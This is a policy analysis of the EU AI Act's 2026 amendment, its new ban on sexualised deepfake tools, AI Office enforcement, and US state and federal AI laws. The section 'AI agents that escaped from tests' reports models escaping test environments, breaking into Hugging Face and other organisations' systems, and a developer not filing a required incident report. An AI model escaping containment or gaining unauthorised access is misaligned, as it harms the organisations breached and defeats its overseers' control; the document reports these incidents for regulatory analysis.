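The Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no new ban. Around the New Year, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children, which caused public outrage in many countries. The Parliament and the member states then added a ban on AI tools that produce such material. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, reported in May that the ban was part of their provisional deal. It takes effect in December 2026 and covers images, video and audio.

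The preamble attributes the ban to the widespread use of these tools since the Act's adoption. The tools were a new technology causing new harm, and governments without a comparable AI law were also responding. In May 2025, for example, the United States made it a federal crime to publish such images.

The Act did make the ban easier to pass, because it already had a list of prohibited practices and required the Commission to keep that list under review. The attempt to loosen the Act also helped, because it put a bill before the Parliament just as public anger was rising. Combining the delay with a popular ban may also have made the bill harder to oppose, which would fit the few votes against it and the many abstentions.

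The AI Office's larger role is closer to what critics of early regulation fear. It will now supervise some AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission, which runs the office, proposed this expansion itself. National authorities were slow to start, so there was also a practical case for giving the work to an existing body. The change affects who enforces the Act much more than what companies have to do.

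The AI Office is still small for its task. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported in 2026 that only 40 of the office's staff worked on AI safety.

### Who defended the Act

The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, defended parts of the Act in a joint opinion. The Commission had wanted to drop the duty to register a system in a public database when its use appears on the high-risk list but its supplier has decided that it is not high-risk. The authorities warned that dropping this duty would encourage companies to claim without good reason that their systems are not high-risk. They also wanted companies to use sensitive personal data to detect bias only when strictly necessary.

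The authorities seem to have won both points, since the final preamble includes the "strictly necessary" condition and White & Case does not list the end of registration among the changes. They also had institutional interests. Inside Privacy's *European Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus* notes that they asked for observer status on the European Artificial Intelligence Board and a role in EU-run schemes for testing AI under supervision.

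Campaign groups opposed the wider Digital Omnibus but could not prevent the delay, and have since concentrated on enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November letter to EU leaders from three non-profit groups, two MEPs and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to use all its powers over the most capable models, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want it to check companies' claims about matters such as computing power, because the strictest duties depend on what developers themselves declare. The Act has given these groups a law to defend and a reason to ask for more, but their main argument is that AI became more dangerous in 2026.

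Companies that had spent money on compliance had a reason to defend the original dates, since a delay helps rivals that did nothing, but there is little public sign that they organised to do so. This may be because the standards were unfinished, which left companies with little to invest in. A delay also does less harm to them than a repeal, which might make their early work worthless. So far, the high-risk rules have not created the kind of business support that protected airline deregulation.

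### Did the delay solve anything?

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. She thinks the Act's underlying problems are overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems, and the amendment left most of those demands in place.

The Commission presented the amendment as a simplification that would help companies. The Parliament described it as a way to support companies while keeping the Act's main provisions. The preamble states that the changes would not reduce protection for health, safety or fundamental rights.

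Raposo is mostly right about the high-risk duties. White & Case, which advises companies on compliance, welcomed the extra time but says it does not materially reduce the work required. Her description fits the rest of the amendment less well, because the narrower definition of a safety component will permanently take some systems out of the high-risk category and the new ban extends the law.

The extra time may still turn out to be what companies needed, if the standards are ready by December 2027. If the standards are late again, industry can ask for another delay and further concessions. New York's landlords gained from repeated deadlines in much the same way when the state's rent laws came up for renewal.

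### AI agents that escaped from tests

Before the amendment took effect, some MEPs already thought the Act was too weak. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* reported their concern about models such as Anthropic's Mythos. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

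Google later disclosed a similar incident. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also says that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape in May involving the software repository RubyGems.

The AI Office began sending information requests to the leading developers within weeks of gaining its new powers. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside testing and monitoring of how people use the models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The security questions included whether developers ran models in environments the models could not escape. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies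 had changed afterwards.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations may follow in December or January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission has so far only sent requests and is assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's annual worldwide sales.

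### The research exemption

The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not cover what happened. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. If that model falls outside the definition, the duties to assess its risks and report its incidents may not apply.

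Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this problem in October. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told the outlet that the Act very clearly does not apply to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays his comments, including his view that lawmakers never imagined agents escaping from tests.

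A Commission official made the opposing argument to Euronews, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. In September, the Commission had taken a broader position, telling Tech Policy Press that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement.

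The Commission's two statements are hard to reconcile. If the duties apply throughout a model's life, it is unclear why the Commission would have to wait for an escape before enforcing them. The narrower position also has a weakness, because the exemption depends on how a developer uses a model, not on where the damage occurs. Andrš (2026) offers a plausible alternative to Scannell's reading in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, arguing that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. A company that uses a model in its daily work is doing more than testing a prototype. People familiar with the planned investigations also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

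### Proposals to close the gap

Several people have proposed new rules for testing, but the Commission has not proposed to change the exemption. Van Sparrentak comes closest, with a plan for a liability act that would make companies pay for damage their models cause during testing and development. This would leave the AI Act's exemption unchanged but give companies a financial reason to contain their models.

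The idea has some unlikely support. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Socialist MEPs want the Commission to bring back the AI liability directive it proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that scientific advisers have also called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use.

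MEPs who want a liability act face strong opposition. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish centre-right MEP who helped lead the Parliament's work on the 2026 amendment, says the AI Act is already a full set of rules and that parts of it have yet to apply. Virkkunen has repeatedly called the Act sufficient. Only the Commission can formally propose most EU laws, and it withdrew the last liability proposal, so these MEPs have to persuade it to make a new one.

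Some of the pressure comes from bodies that owe their role to the Act, such as the Scientific Panel it created, for which the Commission recruited 60 experts. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. According to Euronews, the experts worried that developers' safety practices were inadequate and that many incidents might go unreported. Pressure also came from the EU's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group, which are both older than the Act. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they urged the Commission in November to preserve existing law and let regulation develop with the technology.

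The incidents would probably have led to demands for action even without the Act. In October the US Federal Trade Commission, which has no general AI law to enforce, also demanded safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios. If the EU narrows the research exemption, it will be fixing a weakness in its first rule. But this weakness differs from the loopholes in banking and chip controls, because the companies would have tested their models anyway and there is no evidence that they did so to escape the Act.

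## US state AI laws: repeal in Colorado, growth from California

Colorado modelled its first AI law on the EU's. Both laws were changed before their main duties applied, but the EU postponed most of those duties, while Colorado dropped many of them for good. California's governor vetoed an ambitious bill in 2024, signed a more modest one in 2025 and approved many more AI laws in 2026. The differences between state laws have also led the federal government to consider both blocking them and writing its own rules.

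### Colorado's law of 2024

The Colorado AI Act covered software that plays a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, medical care and similar matters, mainly to prevent discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* explains that companies using such software had to take reasonable care, which they could show by running a risk management programme based on federal guidance. They also had to assess the software's likely impact, tell people about the decisions and give them a way to challenge the results. Developers had to document their systems' uses, testing and risks.

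Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 but said that its "complex compliance regime" needed amending. He soon formed a working group to propose changes. In 2025 legislators could not agree on what to change, so they postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law, and the US Justice Department also challenged it in court. Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the court then ordered him not to begin enforcing the law, or any replacement passed during that legislative session, until two weeks after it ruled on xAI's request for an injunction.

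Polis signed the replacement, SB 189, on 14 May 2026, before the court had ruled. Both houses had passed it by overwhelming majorities, and it takes effect in January 2027 unless the court blocks it.

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Assess a system's likely impact | Yes | No |
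| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Tell people that the company uses such a system | Yes | Yes, in less detail |
| Let people challenge a bad outcome | Yes | Yes, with detailed rules for human review |

Suppose a landlord uses scoring software and rejects an applicant for a flat. Under the 2024 law, the landlord would have needed a risk programme and an impact assessment. Under the 2026 law, the landlord must tell applicants about the software and, within 30 days of a refusal, explain what part it played. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for human review, which, as far as is commercially reasonable, must be done by a trained person who can overrule the software. The landlord and the developer must keep records for at least three years.

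Davis Wright Tremaine says the new law "dramatically narrows" companies' duties, while Goodwin calls it "far from a deregulatory measure". Both are partly right, because the law requires much less of companies but probably applies to more decisions. Software no longer has to be a "substantial factor" in a decision for the law to apply, only more than a trivial one, and banks and credit unions have lost their exemption.

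The law also stops developers and users from shifting responsibility for discrimination to each other by contract. Goodwin expects some companies to respond by doing the testing that the legislature no longer requires. The firm sells advice on such matters, but a company that may have to defend its software in court has a reason to test it.

### Why nobody saved the law

A person who gets a job after a human reviews an automated rejection has a reason to defend the law that required the review. Colorado's law had never applied, so it had helped nobody in this way. Most of the people it would have protected had probably never heard of it.

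Few companies probably had much reason to defend Colorado's law either. Some may have begun to build risk programmes, but it made sense to wait because the governor had wanted changes since the day he signed the law. Airline deregulation survived because companies had reorganised around it, but the future of Colorado's law was too uncertain for companies to do the same.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, objected that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. EPIC existed long before Colorado's law and did not depend on it. The law's opponents were also well organised before it passed, and the prospect of its costs gave them a reason to act. This is negative feedback, although companies were reacting mostly to costs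 they had not yet paid.

Federal pressure may have hurried Colorado's legislature, but it cannot explain why the governor and industry originally wanted a narrower law. President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in December 2025, and the department later went to court over Colorado's. Governor Polis had asked for amendments about a year and a half before that order.

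Colorado's replacement law may be better at creating supporters. Unlike the credit forms that SoRelle studied, its notices must explain people's rights after a bad outcome, so an applicant who gets a second hearing may know that a law made it possible.

### California's second attempt

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained much more than the safety certifications that Ball criticised. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, an official analysis of one version, describes outside audits from 2028 and a duty on operators of large computer clusters to check who their customers are. That version would also have allowed the new state office, starting in 2027, to change the definition of a covered model. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom objected that the bill based strict standards on a model's size without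 properly considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting.

The law he signed in September 2025, SB 53, mostly requires disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model above the 10^26 threshold must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each model they release. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill set no particular standards for these documents. A developer with a weak safety plan can therefore comply by publishing the plan and following it.

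California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that the bill lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against it.

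SB 53 also provides for its own revision. It requires two annual reports, both first due by January 2027, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The state's emergency services office must summarise the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The Department of Technology must advise legislators on whether to update definitions such as "frontier model".

Regular advice makes an amendment more likely, but the amendment could widen or narrow the law. The department might, for example, recommend a higher threshold to exempt small companies. It cannot change the threshold itself, which rules out one of the ways Ball found that SB 1047 could expand.

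### New York's version

New York's legislature passed its own bill on frontier models, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. California's law therefore cannot have caused New York's bill. SB 53 did influence the final version, because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

New York's law still differs from California's in that it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and has a new office in the state's financial regulator oversee developers. On the whole, though, California's mild law seems to have made New York's milder. Companies could point to SB 53 as a workable standard and argue that a second state should not require something different.

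### Anthropic's call for mandatory testing

Anthropic had supported the laws in California and New York and a similar one in Illinois. In June 2026 the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and proposed a much stricter federal law. Developers would have to test their models for four kinds of danger: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. An independent evaluator would review the results, and the government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise for repeated violations.

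The proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. For example, it would cover a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold, if a large company built it but not if a small start-up did. The spending test resembles the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested.

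Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the change to new evidence in an essay also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real problems. He cited Hayek's argument that regulators often lack the information they need. Disclosure was supposed to supply some of that information. Then Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and Amodei concluded that the risks had arrived.

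The timing fits this explanation, but the evidence came from Anthropic's work with its own model, not from the disclosure laws. Developers had published such findings before any state required them to, and California's first summary of incidents was still more than six months away. If SB 53 had never passed, Anthropic would probably have learned about Mythos Preview's abilities at the same time and drawn the same conclusion.

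Commercial advantage is another possible motive. Anthropic already worked with government testers, so compulsory testing might burden it less than rivals that did not. But the proposal exempts small companies, which makes it a poor way to keep new competitors out. It would also give the government power over Anthropic's releases. In the same month, a government order took two of the company's models off the market. A commercial motive might explain details such as the thresholds, but it does not explain well why Anthropic would ask for the government to have the power to block models.

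The third possibility is that the first laws made the second step easier. Amodei comes close to saying this when he writes that safety advocates had so far favoured measures that would, among other things, "tee up a fast reaction in the future". Critics who see a modest first law as a way to get a stricter one can fairly quote him. But he is describing a plan that supporters had before the laws passed, not demand for more regulation created by a law's side effects. Anthropic's influence also does not come from SB 53.

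Amodei also says that even stricter measures may become necessary if AI systems start to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes. He wants to wait for evidence before designing those measures, much as he did with testing.

### A profession of AI auditors

California has since begun to regulate the auditors who would check AI developers' work, through two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations that can verify AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, which are assessments of internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law.

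Xinhua reports that OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, saying that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

The auditors could become the constituency that critics of early regulation expect. They will have state approval that keeps out competitors, and each new law that requires an audit will bring them work. Their influence cannot explain the laws passed so far, because the profession hardly exists yet. It is unclear how much business they will get from SB 53, which does not require outside audits, though California's new law on chatbots and children does.

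### Chatbots and children

California's first chatbot law, SB 243, passed in October 2025 and covers companion chatbots, which can keep up something like a relationship with a user. Companies must have a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind children at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Some child safety groups had withdrawn their support for the bill because of what they called "industry-friendly exemptions", according to a news report carried by ArcaMax.

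These groups preferred AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harm, such as encouraging suicide. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025) reported that nearly 70 organisations supported the bill. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 but promised to work on another bill in 2026 that would build on SB 243.

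Common Sense Media, the child safety group that had sponsored AB 1064, then joined with OpenAI to propose a ballot measure on chatbots. Other campaigners disliked both the measure and bypassing the legislature, and the two organisations dropped it. Legislators still used its framework as a starting point for two bills, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The legislators who introduced those bills eventually backed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT.

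SB 1119 passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Companies must assess the risks to children before releasing a new companion chatbot, limit how long children can use it, and pay for independent audits. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, the company must alert the child's parents. The version the committee considered in July set default limits of one hour per conversation and two hours a day. The California Senate's *A Victory for Children* adds that families can sue over some violations.

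Newsom signed 12 other bills on children's online safety the same day (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One of them, AB 1709, requires social media companies either to remove features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for users under 16 or to bar those users from their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had asked him to veto the bill because it could amount to a social media ban for that age group.

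California therefore went from a mild chatbot law to a much stricter one in 11 months. The first law, SB 243, probably did little to cause the second, SB 1119. SB 243 had applied for only six months when the committee considered SB 1119, and companies' first yearly reports under SB 243 are not due until July 2027, so legislators had almost no evidence of its effects. They cited the harm to children, and Raine had died before SB 243 passed. The main campaigners had wanted a stricter law from the beginning.

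The earlier laws did make SB 1119 easier to write. It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, and GovBuddy's *SB 1119* shows that it amends the same section of state code. Companies will use an age signal that another 2025 law already requires to identify which users are children. Ofcom's list of age checks helped British ministers in much the same way.

Opponents also used SB 243 to argue against the new bill. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained in July that the two overlapped. OpenAI supported the final law, which follows a framework the company had helped draft.

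### Washington's attempts to stop the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill, and a second attempt later that year also failed.

Trump then acted without Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, he created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and told officials to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

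None of these measures is a statute, and EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law without one. As Broadband Breakfast notes, Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled on the challenges to it, so the administration's legal theories remain largely untested. California passed its 2026 laws despite the order, and Goodwin says the federal campaign has not slowed state lawmaking.

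On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Californian Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft House bill called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, but not how people use it. In return, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), federal law would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans, disclose the risks of each new model before release, and hire licensed auditors every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it lasted, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation in total.

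The audit and disclosure duties would expire after three years along with the freeze, unless Congress renewed them. Both sides could then demand concessions at each renewal, as with New York's rent laws.

House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer groups also opposed it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

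In July the sponsors put the parts on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still pass laws to protect children and apply their general laws to AI companies. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

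### Are state rules producing federal ones?

The June draft borrowed heavily from California's SB 53. It too applied its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and called their safety plans "frontier AI frameworks". Its definition of catastrophic risk used nearly the same thresholds: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. These similarities are good evidence that the state law shaped the federal proposal, which went further than SB 53 by adding audits and daily fines.

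The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also list avoiding a patchwork of state regulations as one aim in their summary of the bill, as cited in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such a patchwork would not exist without earlier state rules.

The politics of preemption helps explain why the federal bills became stricter. Many companies want one national standard instead of different state laws. Two attempts in Congress to block state laws while putting little in their place failed, so supporters of preemption had to offer federal requirements to win votes. Companies burdened by state rules can therefore end up helping to create national regulation, as can a constituency that supports it.

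New technology is again a strong rival explanation. Models that can find thousands of software flaws would have worried Congress even if no state had passed a law. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors said they also aimed to protect Americans from catastrophic risk, and OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. State laws probably explain the wording of the federal proposals and the attempt to trade duties for preemption, but they explain less of the concern about the most powerful models.

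A federal law might also reduce regulation in some states, because a fixed national standard would override stricter state rules on the same subject. California's Costa-Hawkins Act similarly overrode some of its cities' rent controls. Anthropic therefore says Congress should override state law only if the federal standard is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, and only on the matters that standard covers.

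### After the elections of November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to set a minimum standard. The federal law would override weaker state laws, but states could keep laws that protect people better.

This would be difficult to apply. For example, the federal law might require audits and give developers 15 days to report an incident, while a state requires reports within three days but no audits. A court might have to decide whether to compare the whole laws or each duty separately. A minimum standard would also leave companies with different rules in different states, which is the problem they want Congress to solve, so they would have less reason to accept new federal duties.

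President Trump could veto such a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. His administration has asked for a light national standard that replaces state laws, while many Democrats want a stronger one that allows some state laws to remain. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) expects that the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. A compromise is possible because Obernolte and Trahan have already worked together on the subject, but if their bill does not pass by early January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

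The states can act without waiting for Congress. Colorado's replacement law and New York's RAISE Act are due to take effect in January 2027. By then, California's Department of Technology must give legislators its first advice on whether to change the definitions in SB 53.
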